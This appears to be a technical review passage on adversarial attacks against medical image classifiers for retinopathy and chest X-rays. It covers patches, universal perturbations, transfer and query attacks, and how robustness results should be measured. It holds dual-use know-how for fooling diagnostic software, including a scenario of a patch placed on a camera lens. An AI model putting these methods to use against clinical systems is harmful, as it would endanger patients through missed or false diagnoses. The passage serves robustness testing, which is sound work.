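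Finlayson and colleagues made adversarial patches with a scale of 0.4, using full access to the parameters of their ResNet-50 networks. As a control, they made "natural" patches from the unaltered medical images to which the network assigned the highest probability of the target class.

| Accuracy | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 91.0% | 94.9% |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 92.1% |
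| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% |

An adversarial patch's computed pattern clearly matters far more than the fact that it covers part of the image. On fundus photographs, the natural patch used as a control lowered accuracy by 12.5 points, while the adversarial patch lowered it to almost zero. The natural patch did more harm to the chest X-ray network than its accuracy suggests, since the AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. It is also an imperfect control, because a patch cut from a diseased retina contains real lesions, and a classifier that labels the image "referable" may be correct. A plain grey patch of the same size would isolate the effect of hiding tissue.

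Reducing accuracy to near zero almost certainly required two patches, one for each answer. A single patch that turned every answer into "referable" would leave the truly referable photographs correctly classified. To make the classifier get every image wrong, the tester has to check each image's correct label and apply the patch that produces the opposite answer.

### What a patch covers

The paper gives the patch's scale as 0.4, without a unit. If this means 40% of the image's width, a round patch covers about 13% of a square image and a square patch covers 16%. If it means 40% of the image's area, the patch covers 40%. A patch of any of these sizes could hide a few microaneurysms or the thin rim of air that marks a small pneumothorax.

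If a patch on a photograph of a healthy retina changes the classifier's output from "not referable" to "referable", the new output is a real error, because covering part of a retina can't give it retinopathy. A change from "referable" to "not referable" may only mean that the patch hid the disease. Testers can rule this out by keeping the patch away from marked lesions, or by asking a specialist to grade the photograph with a grey patch in the same place.

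Much smaller patches can work on everyday photographs. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, describe earlier work in which patches covering 2% of the image, placed away from the main object, made a classifier give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Their own network includes a filter meant to remove patches, yet four patches, each covering 1% of the image, reduced its accuracy from 79.8% to 46.3%.

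A patch of that size would fit outside the retina. In a 224-pixel photograph whose circle touches all four sides, each black corner has room for a square 32 pixels wide, which is 2% of the image. A patch placed there would test a fundus classifier much better than a patch of scale 0.4, because it would not cover any of the retina.

A patch is visible to anyone who looks at the photograph, so the attack makes sense only where no person checks the images. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist could stick a patch to the camera lens so that an outside company's software would classify every photograph as positive. Because this requires no change to the file, a digital fingerprint stored at capture would still match the patched photograph.

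The patch was tested only by pasting it into image files. On a camera lens it would be out of focus, like dirt, and would appear as a blurred shadow without its fine detail. An attacker could include blur among the random transformations used to design the patch, but the patch might then have to be larger. It would also leave the same mark on every photograph, which the camera's operator or anyone who opened two files would probably notice.

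### One perturbation for a whole dataset

A universal perturbation also works on many images, but it covers the whole image and stays faint. The attacker looks for one perturbation $\rho$, no larger than a limit ξ, that changes the prediction for as many images as possible. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, built theirs up as follows:

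1. Start with $\rho = 0$.
2. Pick a training image at random and add $\rho$ to it. If the classifier already gives a wrong or wanted answer, go on to the next image.
3. If not, compute a small FGSM step for the image with $\rho$ added.
4. If the step changes the answer as intended, add it to $\rho$. If $\rho$ is now too large, project it back to the limit.
5. Go through the rest of the training images, and repeat the whole pass up to 15 times.

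Projection keeps the total perturbation $\rho$ bounded however many images contribute to it. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks all of $\rho$, as in PGD, so later images can weaken what earlier ones added. The original method used DeepFool at the third step, but FGSM needs less computation and can also target a chosen class.

*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) expresses its perturbation limits as percentages of the images' average norm. The chest X-rays had an average L2 norm of 40,738, so a 2% limit is 815. Over 299 by 299 greyscale pixels, that is a typical change of about 2.7 grey levels per pixel. PGD needed less than one grey level in Ma and colleagues' tests, but it could compute a new perturbation for each X-ray.

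### Universal attacks on chest X-rays

Hirano and colleagues fine-tuned seven networks to distinguish X-rays showing pneumonia from normal ones. They used 1,800 X-rays for training and 540 for testing, half from each class. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, then attacked networks of the same kind with perturbations generated from ImageNet photographs converted to greyscale.

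| Perturbation, on Inception V3 | Limit | Classified as normal | Classified as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Built on chest X-rays | 2% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| Random | 4% | 55.7% | 45.0% |
| Built on chest X-rays | 4% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Built on everyday photographs | 4% | 97.6% | 60.0% |

*Each column gives the share of all test X-rays that received the wanted answer. The 2% rows are from Hirano and colleagues, the 4% rows from Minagi and colleagues.*

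The random perturbations score about one half because they change almost none of the network's answers. Half of the 540 test X-rays are normal, and the network classifies 97.6% of the set correctly, so before any attack it labels about half the X-rays "normal" and the other half "pneumonia". A fairer measure is how often an attack changes the answer for X-rays of the other class. The attack towards normal changed the answer for 92% of the pneumonia X-rays, and the attack towards pneumonia did so for 87% of the normal ones. Random perturbations are still a useful control, because they show that a change of this size does little harm unless its pattern is chosen deliberately.

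The other six networks did no better, with 94.8% to 98.3% of X-rays classified as normal and 92.0% to 95.2% as pneumonia. (Hirano and colleagues also attacked a classifier of retinal scans, but those were optical coherence tomography, which shows a cross-section of the retina, so the numbers don't apply to fundus photographs.)

Adding the same perturbation to every image shifts a linear classifier's weighted sum by the same amount each time. With two classes, the perturbation can push predictions towards pneumonia or towards normal, but not both, so an attack that accepts any wrong answer can change at most about half of the predictions on a balanced test set. The two VGG networks behaved this way at a perturbation limit of 4%, with 49% to 50% of predictions changed. On Inception V3 the rate was 81.7%, because one perturbation changed the prediction to pneumonia for 80% of the normal X-rays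 and to normal for 84% of the pneumonia X-rays.

A similar upper limit applies to the results of Hirano and colleagues' COVID-19 study. Its two networks classified X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or other pneumonia. Universal perturbations with a limit of 2% changed 85.7% to 87.4% of the predictions by making the networks label nearly every X-ray as COVID-19. Since 31 of the 231 test X-rays already had that label, a perturbation that always produced it would change about 87% of the predictions. Random perturbations of the same size changed 13% to 22%, so these networks were also rather sensitive to ordinary noise.

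Perturbations built from everyday photographs were almost as effective as those built from real X-rays at making the network classify images as "normal", but much less effective for "pneumonia". Minagi and colleagues attribute this to the network classifying about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia from the start. The procedure skips images already assigned to the target class, so few photographs were left to use when the target was pneumonia. The results mean that keeping the X-rays secret doesn't prevent the attack, although the attacker still needs the network's parameters.

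A network trained from scratch was more resistant to perturbations built on everyday photographs. With a limit of 8%, these changed only 22% of its predictions, while a limit of 4% was enough to change about half of the fine-tuned network's. Perturbations built on X-rays changed 46% of the predictions made by the network trained from scratch.

### Retraining on universal perturbations

Hirano and colleagues also tried to make the Inception V3 network more resistant to universal perturbations. They built ten of them, added one to each image in half of the training set, and trained the network for five more passes. They then tested the retrained network with a new perturbation built against it, and repeated the whole process five times. Accuracy on unaltered X-rays did not fall.

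Retraining worked well against attacks meant to make the classifier predict pneumonia. Their success rate fell from about 95% to about 50%, the level of the random control, and only 9% of normal X-rays still changed class.

After retraining, the success rate of attacks that accept any wrong answer fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but only normal X-rays were better protected. The perturbation no longer changed the classification of any normal X-ray, and the share of pneumonia X-rays that it made the network classify as normal rose from 84% to 92%.

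In the COVID-19 study, the same procedure reduced the rate for one network from 87.4% to 22.1%, but the network still misclassified 45% of the X-rays with other kinds of pneumonia. Both studies tested the retrained networks only with new universal perturbations, which are easier to resist than a perturbation computed for each image.

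## Attacking a model that cannot be inspected

Most of the attacks described so far need the target's parameters, which a company that sells diagnostic software has little reason to release. An attacker without them can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target, or send images to the target and learn from its outputs. These approaches have different requirements, so a success rate for one is poor evidence about the other.

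### Transfer and queries

A transfer attack requires no output from the target model, but the attacker needs enough labelled images to train a surrogate, and the surrogate must be similar enough to the target. Public collections of fundus photographs and chest X-rays make it easy to get enough labelled images, but whether the surrogate is similar enough has to be measured.

A query attack needs no surrogate, but the target has to classify many altered versions of the same image. An attacker who sees probabilities can estimate the input gradient by changing one pixel value at a time:

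$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x+h\,e_i)-\ell(x-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ changes only value $i$. Estimating one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour photograph would take 301,056 queries, so practical methods change many values at once or search at random. Tsai and colleagues used a search to change one to three pixels of an X-ray, which could take about 10,000 queries per image. An attacker who sees only the final label can still search along the decision boundary, as Brendel and colleagues did.

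Some attacks combine the two approaches. *Securing AI-based Healthcare Systems using Blockchain Technology* (2022), a review, describes training a substitute model on a labelled dataset from the target, then relying on adversarial examples made for the substitute to fool the target too.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested only attackers who can't query the target model. That describes an outsider, but a clinic that uses the software sees its output for every patient. Someone at the clinic could probably try a few altered images unnoticed, though 10,000 versions of one X-ray would be conspicuous. A test report should therefore state how many queries the attacker was allowed, even if the number is zero.

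### Why a perturbation transfers

The linear classifier from the section on fixed-limit attacks, with 150,528 weights of ±0.01, shows what a surrogate has to get right. Suppose the surrogate is also linear, with weights of the same size, and its weights have the same sign as the target's for a share $a$ of the pixel values. A sign step computed on the surrogate then lowers the target's score by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \epsilon \times (2a-1)$$

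If all the signs agree, a step of one grey level lowers the score by 5.9, as in a white-box attack. If only half agree, the helpful and harmful changes cancel. The attack overcomes the correct class's lead of 4 if the signs agree for at least 84% of the values at a limit of one grey level, or at least 63% at 2.55 grey levels. An attacker can therefore compensate for a poorer surrogate with a larger perturbation, until people start to notice it.

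The usual explanation for why attacks transfer between real networks is that the networks' decision boundaries are close together. Bortsova and colleagues cite experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the boundaries of different models are on average closer to each other than to the data points. Suppose a photograph is 2 units from the surrogate's boundary and 2.3 units from the target's, measured in the same direction. A minimum-perturbation attack stops just past 2 units and changes only the surrogate's classification, while a fixed-limit attack that continues to 3 units changes both models' classifications.

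This does not explain why the networks' decision boundaries are close to each other. Networks are probably more alike if they share a design, training images or starting weights, and a tester can vary each of these.

### A surrogate that closely matches the target

The best-known medical transfer results used a surrogate very similar to the target. Finlayson and colleagues ran PGD on a separately trained network with the same architecture, then passed the attacked images to the target.

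| Attack | Fundus accuracy | Fundus AUROC | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.937 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.1% | 0.014 |

*Figures from Finlayson and colleagues.*

With about 10,600 fundus photographs in the test set, an accuracy of 0.01% means that the target classified roughly one correctly. On chest X-rays, the attack turned about 84% of the correct predictions into errors. The X-ray AUROC was still close to zero, so the perturbations had moved nearly every diseased image below nearly every healthy one, even though some hadn't crossed the threshold. The target's average confidence on the attacked fundus photographs was 90.9%, almost the same as on unaltered ones. (Patches transferred too, leaving accuracies of 3.9% on fundus photographs and 9.7% on X-rays.)

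Finlayson and colleagues specify only that the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. According to Bortsova and colleagues, it also had the same training data. Both networks were presumably fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights, since Finlayson and colleagues built all their classifiers that way. The attacker lacked the target's final parameters but had matched nearly everything used to produce them. These results are therefore close to the best case for a transfer attack, and don't show how often an outsider would succeed if they had to guess the design and collect the images.

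### Choosing a limit for transfer

Bortsova and colleagues set out to measure how much each of these matches helps. They trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks in three medical domains:

- Referable diabetic retinopathy in the Kaggle fundus photographs.
- The 14 findings and "no finding" in ChestX-ray14.
- Breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes, in 327,680 small microscope images.

They split each development set by patient into two halves, with about 39,000 images in each half of the fundus photograph set and 43,000 in each half of the X-ray set. They could then train a surrogate on the same half as the target or on the other half.

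To find a suitable perturbation limit, they first tried six values of ε from 0.01 to 0.06, on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, using FGSM and 20 steps of PGD. Their formula for PGD has no random start, which makes it BIM in the terms used earlier. They trained all the networks in this part from scratch on the same half of the data.

| ε | Grey levels | Fundus, FGSM | Fundus, PGD | X-ray, FGSM | X-ray, PGD |
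|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 2.55 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 0.04 | 5.1 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.06 | 7.65 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

*AUROC of the target after transfer, from Bortsova and colleagues. Grey levels are converted from ε.*

FGSM transferred better than PGD on fundus photographs at all six perturbation limits, although the difference at 0.06 was only 0.01. PGD can do worse in a transfer test even when it is implemented correctly, because it can exploit details of the surrogate's loss that the target doesn't share. In a white-box test, the same result would be a sign of a faulty attack. FGSM also changed the images more, as measured by structural similarity.

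Shuffling each perturbation's values among the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, tested how much of the damage was ordinary noise. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled versions left the AUROC within 0.01 of its original value. At 0.06, the shuffled FGSM perturbations lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on fundus photographs, so ordinary noise caused part of the damage at that size.

They chose 0.02 for the remaining experiments because it was the largest limit at which the perturbation still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. The first authors judged this by comparing some of the attacked images with the originals side by side, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts as a better method. At 0.02 the perturbation was visible on X-rays but almost imperceptible on fundus photographs, so using the same limit for all three kinds of image may understate what a subtle attack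 on a fundus classifier can do.

### Pretraining

Bortsova and colleagues next compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. They trained all the networks on the same half of the medical images. Each result is an average over FGSM and PGD attacks at ε = 0.02 and over both architectures.

| Target and surrogate | Fundus, same architecture | Fundus, different | X-ray, same architecture | X-ray, different |
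|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Both from scratch | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Pretrained target, surrogate from scratch | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Target from scratch, pretrained surrogate | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

*AUROC after transfer. Without an attack, pretrained targets had 0.94 on fundus photographs and 0.78 on X-rays, and targets from scratch had 0.86 and 0.75.*

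Adversarial images made on a pretrained surrogate fundus network lowered the AUROC of a pretrained target of the same design from 0.94 to 0.00, which closely matches Finlayson and colleagues' result under similar conditions. When the surrogate started from random weights, the same kind of target kept an AUROC of 0.80. An attacker who guessed wrong about pretraining would have lost most of the attack's effect, and a tester who used only the randomly initialized surrogate would have judged a very vulnerable classifier to be fairly robust.

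Perturbations transferred much better between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 when both were pretrained. Pretrained networks of the same design start with identical weights, which could explain why they remain alike, but these two designs can't share starting weights. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks also keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, and that this brings their decision boundaries closer.

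As support, they note that transfer increased most on fundus photographs, where pretraining improved the AUROC most, and less on X-rays, where the AUROC improved less. On the microscope images, pretraining didn't improve the AUROC and reduced transfer. Three datasets are little evidence for such a pattern, and a later experiment in the same paper doesn't fit it. With small training sets, pretraining made the microscope classifiers slightly worse on clean images but more vulnerable to transferred attacks.

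These numbers also affect the claim by Ma and colleagues that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. Bortsova and colleagues point out that the claim came from white-box tests, and write that in their own black-box tests perturbations became visible before they were highly effective. That is true of the fundus networks trained from scratch, but not of the matched pair of pretrained ones, where an almost imperceptible change completely reversed the ranking.

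### Training data and architecture

To measure the effect of the training data, Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on one half of the images and surrogates on the same half, the other half, or about half of the other half. All the networks in this comparison started from random weights.

| Surrogate's training data | Fundus, same architecture | Fundus, different | X-ray, same architecture | X-ray, different |
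|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the target's | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Other patients, same amount | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Other patients, about half as many images | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

*AUROC after transfer at ε = 0.02. Without an attack, the targets had 0.86 on fundus photographs and 0.75 on X-rays.*

Training the surrogate on other patients weakened the attack, even though the images came from the same collection. On fundus photographs this mattered about as much as changing the architecture. On X-rays the architecture mattered more, and once it differed, switching to other patients made almost no further difference. (The paper's discussion gives a 30% to 40% rise in AUROC for fundus and microscope images when the surrogate learned from other patients. With the same architecture, the figures in its table work out at about 27% and 63%.)

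For the fundus networks, halving the surrogate's training set weakened the attack more than changing the patients did. This is probably because a surrogate trained from scratch on fewer photographs is worse at detecting retinopathy, so its gradient matches the target's less closely. A weak transfer result may come from a weak surrogate, so the tester should report the surrogate's accuracy and AUROC on unaltered images.

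Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems with private training data are less susceptible to attack, other things being equal. Their last experiment shows how much other factors matter. They trained the targets on only a tenth of one half of the data (3,906 fundus photographs or 3,989 X-rays) and the surrogates on all of the other half.

A pretrained fundus target reached an AUROC of 0.88 with this small set. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate, trained on none of the target's photographs, lowered that to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.45 when it had a different one. Keeping the training data private therefore gave the fundus classifier little protection when both models had used ImageNet weights. The AUROC of the pretrained X-ray target fell much less, from 0.69 to 0.58 with the same architecture and to 0.62 with a different one.

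Small targets trained from scratch hardly changed under attack, but this is little evidence that they are robust. The fundus target's AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.60, but it already ranked photographs so poorly that it had little performance to lose.

Even the unmatched pairs of target and surrogate were similar, because both halves of each collection came from the same source and had the same grading scheme, and both networks used the same preprocessing. Attacks made with a surrogate trained on another country's photographs could transfer less well. Ghamizi and colleagues tried surrogates trained on different chest X-ray collections, but the lack of a clean baseline limits what we can learn from their results. Bortsova and colleagues also trained very few networks for each combination, so small differences in the tables, such as 0.64 against 0.65, may be due to chance.

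### A lesion-based classifier of retinopathy

Changing what the target learns to detect could reduce transfer further. One reading of Shah and colleagues' comparison of direct and lesion-based designs supports this. According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, the attacked images came from an iterated FGSM attack on a network modelled on AlexNet. These images reduced accuracy by 45% for a convolutional network modelled on the compact ENet design, and by 0.6% for the lesion-based hybrid.

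These figures could be percentage points or relative reductions. Shah and colleagues' abstract gives no numbers, and Zbrzezny and Grzybowski's description gives no accuracy before the attack. If the convolutional network began at 90%, a drop of 45 points would leave 45%, and a relative drop of 45% would leave 49.5%. The difference between the designs is large on either reading, but quoting the figures as percentage points would require the original baselines.

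The comparison favours the hybrid because the ENet-style network was much more similar to the surrogate. Both learned to output a diagnosis, while the hybrid's detectors learned to find lesions. A perturbation that works on one task may have little effect on the other, even if the second system is not robust. A target that resists perturbations from one surrogate may also fail completely against another. In Bortsova and colleagues' tests, changing only the surrogate's starting weights moved a pretrained fundus target's AUROC from 0.00 to 0.80.

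The hybrid's detectors are convolutional networks, so its developers could test it directly by computing gradients through all the detectors and the step that combines their outputs. If that step has no usable gradient, they could attack the detectors' scores jointly and then check whether the final diagnosis changes. The existing result shows only that these perturbations didn't transfer to the hybrid. Its white-box robustness remains unknown until someone runs such a test.

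All the attacked photographs also showed referable retinopathy, so the test measured only missed disease. A hybrid may have an advantage in this test because an attack has to hide enough lesions to change the overall result. Making a healthy eye look diseased might be easier if one false detection is enough.

### The 2026 multi-metric study

Curl and colleagues published a much larger transfer experiment in April 2026. They used four convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3) and three vision transformers (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin). Each network served as surrogate and as target for the others in its family, with seven attacks, five limits and four datasets. This gave 3,500 combinations, including the white-box ones, but they did not test transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

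Transfer success, averaged over datasets and attacks, was 91.1% to 93.4% for every pair of transformers. Among the convolutional networks, it ranged from about 72% with ResNet-50 as the target to about 82% with Inception-v3. On CheXpert X-rays, transfer success was 100% for the transformers and 52.8% for the convolutional networks. Curl and colleagues attribute the 52.8% figure to CheXpert's multiple labels. They warn that an attacker with access to one transformer could mislead others more than 91% of the time.

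The results don't support that warning, because they show no sign that the attacks transferred. As noted earlier, these networks had no medical training, and the success rate includes their original errors. Guessing among five equally common retinal grades would by itself give a success rate of 80%. In the transfer tests, all six attacks, from one-step FGSM to far more elaborate methods, averaged between 80.5% and 81.4%. The attacks evidently did work with full access to the target, including its gradient. FGSM then reached 91.5% and the five iterated attacks at least 97.7%.

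The seventh attack combined gradients from several networks and reached 92.3% success, which Curl and colleagues attribute to better transfer. They describe it as using all the surrogates in a family. If that included the target, as the wording implies, the attack wasn't black-box. This would also explain why its white-box success was almost the same, at 93.4%. A fair version would exclude the target each time.

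The grid of surrogates and targets is still a good design. It would show whether transformers share more weaknesses than convolutional networks do if the networks were fine-tuned and each one's error rate on unaltered images were reported.

### What a realistic black-box test has to vary

A single surrogate can give almost any answer, so the test should cover a range of attackers, from one who has matched the target's design and data to one who has matched neither:

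- **Starting weights:** at least one pretrained surrogate and one trained from scratch, whatever the target used.
- **Training data:** the target's own images, other patients from the same source, and a collection from elsewhere, with surrogates trained on different numbers of images.
- **Architecture and preprocessing:** at least one close match and one clear mismatch for each.
- **Attack and limit:** one-step and iterated attacks at several limits, with the largest acceptable change set separately for fundus photographs and X-rays.
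- **Queries:** none, a handful, and as many as the threat model allows, with a record of whether the attacker sees probabilities or only labels.

Changing one factor at a time would save work but miss combinations such as pretraining together with private data. If the budget allows only a few surrogates, it makes sense to test combinations of starting weights and training data first, and to train each surrogate more than once from different random seeds.

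The tester also needs a shuffled copy of each perturbation as a control, and a white-box attack on the same images. If a transferred perturbation makes the target misclassify an image on which the white-box attack failed at the same perturbation limit, the white-box attack was too weak for that image.

How to combine results from several surrogates depends on whether the attacker can query the target and try again. Suppose five surrogates each produce attacks that mislead the target on 30% of images. An attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback succeeds 30% of the time, so the average is the right figure. An attacker who sees the target's answer and can try again needs only one of the five attacks to work. That would happen for 83% of images if the successes were independent, but for only 30% if they always fell on the same images. The tester should therefore report both the average and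 the share of images on which at least one attack succeeded.

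## Judging the results

The same attack can look severe or almost harmless, depending on which metrics a study reports. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. The success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, also report a fooling ratio, which is the share of all images whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

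### Accuracy on unbalanced data

Suppose a test set has 94 X-rays of healthy chests and 6 that show a pneumothorax. The classifier detects 5 of the 6 and wrongly flags 5 healthy chests. An attacker who wants negative reports then perturbs all 100 X-rays until the classifier labels them all healthy.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Diseased X-rays detected (sensitivity) | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
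| Healthy X-rays cleared (specificity) | 89 of 94 | 94 of 94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 50% |

Accuracy stays the same even though the classifier now misses every pneumothorax. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, falls to the level of guessing. The success rate is only 5.3% (5 out of 94), while the fooling ratio is 10% because it also counts the five false alarms that changed. Calculating the success rate from clean and robust accuracy alone would give 0%, because that method is valid only if wrong predictions stay wrong.

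Unequal class sizes could also explain why the two-class chest network of Ma and colleagues had an accuracy of 93.99% but an AUROC of only 0.61. Their table of datasets doesn't give the class sizes, but in the example, a program that called every X-ray healthy would score 94%. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. If pneumothorax was rare and the network already missed most cases, nearly all the attack's successes were false alarms on healthy chests. The result would then be little evidence of how easily an attacker could hide a pneumothorax.

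Finlayson and colleagues' natural-patch control shows the same pattern on chest X-rays, with an accuracy of 92.1% and an AUROC of 0.539. Comparing sensitivity and specificity before and after the attack would show whether it caused false negatives, false positives or both.

### What an AUROC of 0 means

The AUROC is the share of all pairs of one diseased and one healthy image in which the diseased image has the higher score. The example has 94 × 6, or 564, such pairs. An AUROC of 1 means the diseased image scores higher in all of them, and guessing gets about 282 right. Ma and colleagues' AUROC of 0.61 would correspond to about 344 pairs, and the 0.539 with the natural patch to about 304.

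At an AUROC of 0, every diseased image scores below every healthy one. Reversing the scores would give a perfect ranking, so they still carry all the information about who is ill. At 0.5 they carry none, at least as a ranking. Heavy noise or blur destroys information and moves the AUROC towards 0.5. To move it towards 0, an attack has to lower the scores of diseased images and raise those of healthy ones, which requires knowing the correct labels. (A clinic couldn't repair the damage by reversing its classifier's answers, because it wouldn't know which images someone had attacked.)

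With two classes and one threshold, an accuracy of 0% always means an AUROC of 0, but the converse is false. If the ranking is reversed but all the scores stay below the threshold, the classifier labels every patient healthy, which is correct for the healthy ones.

Xu and colleagues report that PGD reduced the accuracy of their retinopathy network from 89.0% to 0.0%, but reduced the AUROC only from 0.971 to 0.263. The AUROC probably stayed above zero because the task, as they describe it, has more than two classes. The top answer can then be wrong for every photograph while the score for, say, severe disease is still often higher in eyes that have it.

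Another two of their figures can't both be right if both describe the same images. The accuracy of their skin cancer network fell from 87.5% to 0.0%, so at least 87.5% of its predictions must have changed, but the reported fooling ratio is slightly lower, at 85.5%.

### Accuracy plotted against the limit

Robust accuracy at one perturbation limit, ε, is a single point on a curve of accuracy against ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy, where ε is 0, and for a perfect attack it never rises as ε grows.

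The curve of accuracy against attack limit matters most when comparing classifiers. Suppose one classifier gets 90% right without an attack, 60% when the attack is limited to one grey level and 5% when it is limited to two, while another gets 85%, 50% and 30%. The first looks more robust at one grey level but much less robust at two. Ma and colleagues' plots let readers compare results at the limit that matters to them, but Finlayson and colleagues report results at only one limit.

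*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two common ways to reduce robustness to one number: the average worst-case loss for changes within a limit, and the average or median smallest distance to an error. The choice between average and median can matter. The four photographs in the section on minimum perturbations have distances of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 3 grey levels. Their median distance is 0.75 and their average is 1.2, but only one of the four can withstand a change as large as the average.

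Curl and colleagues argue that success rates should be reported with other measures, because in their tests the success rate had almost no correlation with the size or visibility of the perturbation. For the transformers, its correlations with L2 size, structural similarity and PSNR (a measure of image quality) were between −0.04 and 0.05. The advice is good, but these correlations don't support it, because the success rate includes errors the networks made before the attack, which can't depend on the perturbation's size. The near-perfect correlation between L2 size and PSNR is expected, since the software calculates PSNR from the squared differences that make up the L2 norm.

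### Ghamizi and colleagues' survey and experiment

The 16 chest X-ray studies from 2018 to 2021 that Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed leave large gaps. Each used only one collection of chest X-rays. Nine tested only two-class networks, nine tested a single architecture, and only two included a strong defence. Fourteen used attacks that can be strong, such as PGD, but Ghamizi and colleagues say the studies ran these attacks for few steps and with small limits on how much the image could change. That criticism matters less when the attack already reduced accuracy to zero, as in the studies by Finlayson and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues.

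Their own experiment is much broader. They attacked six DenseNet-121 networks, each trained on a different collection or on a combination of collections, and a ResNet-50 trained on the combination. Every network scores 18 findings. Because an X-ray can show several diseases and radiologists disagree about them, they replaced ordinary accuracy with a top-$k$ version:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{|T_k \cap P_k|}{k}$$

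Here $P_k$ is the set of $k$ findings that the network ranks highest and $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ correct labels. For $k=3$, an image with two matches scores 67%. Ranking the findings at random would give about 6% for $k=1$ and 17% for $k=3$.

The formula is ambiguous for ordinary labels, which are only 0 or 1. If an X-ray shows only effusion, the other 17 labels tie for second and third place in $T_3$. The software has to pick two of them arbitrarily, so a network that ranks effusion first may score 33% or 100%. For an X-ray with no findings, even the top label is arbitrary.

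The main comparison used ChestX-ray14 images and 25 steps of PGD at 1/255.

| Training collection | Top-1, direct attack | Top-1, transferred | Top-3, direct attack | Top-3, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78% | 15.66–15.81% | 21.41% | 21.59–21.75% |
| CheXpert | 1.62% | 1.31–1.38% | 6.28% | 6.09–6.41% |
| PadChest | 8.25% | 9.00–9.97% | 34.94% | 34.88–35.41% |
| MIMIC | 8.16% | 8.00–8.47% | 27.94% | 27.00–27.47% |
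| RSNA | 8.09% | 7.09–7.28% | 21.16% | 26.06–27.62% |
| Combined | 4.78% | 2.25–2.53% | 32.12% | 36.12–36.78% |

*Accuracy after the attack, from Ghamizi and colleagues. The transferred columns give the range over five surrogates.*

They conclude that the ChestX-ray14 network is ten times as robust as the CheXpert one, that combining collections makes networks less robust, and that earlier claims of 100% success for PGD are "far from true". All three conclusions assume that the attack was strong and that the networks were accurate before it.

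### Signs that the attack missed errors

Top-1 accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06% when Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit on how much the attack could change an image. A perfect attack can't produce a rise, since the attacker could reuse the image found at the smaller limit. The researchers suggest that 25 steps may be too few to search the larger space.

In a second comparison, the direct attack on the network trained on the combined collections left 4.78% of 5,120 X-rays, or about 245, correctly classified, while attacks transferred from other networks left 115 to 130. So on at least 115 X-rays, a perturbation made without access to the network caused an error and the direct attack didn't. By the test in the previous section, the direct attack was too weak for those images.

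The risk-weighted attack described below reduced the ChestX-ray14 network's top-1 accuracy to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% for the ordinary attack. If both attacks had the same limit, the ordinary one again missed many errors, because any wrong answer counted as a success for it.

More steps might not have helped. With several findings, the usual loss adds up the errors on all 18 scores. An attack can raise this loss by making 17 absent findings look more likely without changing which finding ranks first, and top-1 accuracy depends only on the top-ranked finding. If Ghamizi and colleagues used this loss, they optimised the attack for a different goal from the one they measured. The attack did change the rankings, since top-3 accuracy fell from 34.56% at 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255.

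Ghamizi and colleagues don't report top-1 accuracy for unattacked images, only that every network had an average AUROC above 0.79. Within each column, the transferred results hardly depend on which network supplied the perturbation. The simplest explanation is that the transferred perturbations did very little and that these figures are close to the accuracy on unattacked images. If so, the network trained on the combined collections would have ranked the correct finding first on about one X-ray in 40 before any attack, and the direct attack would have doubled its top-1 accuracy.

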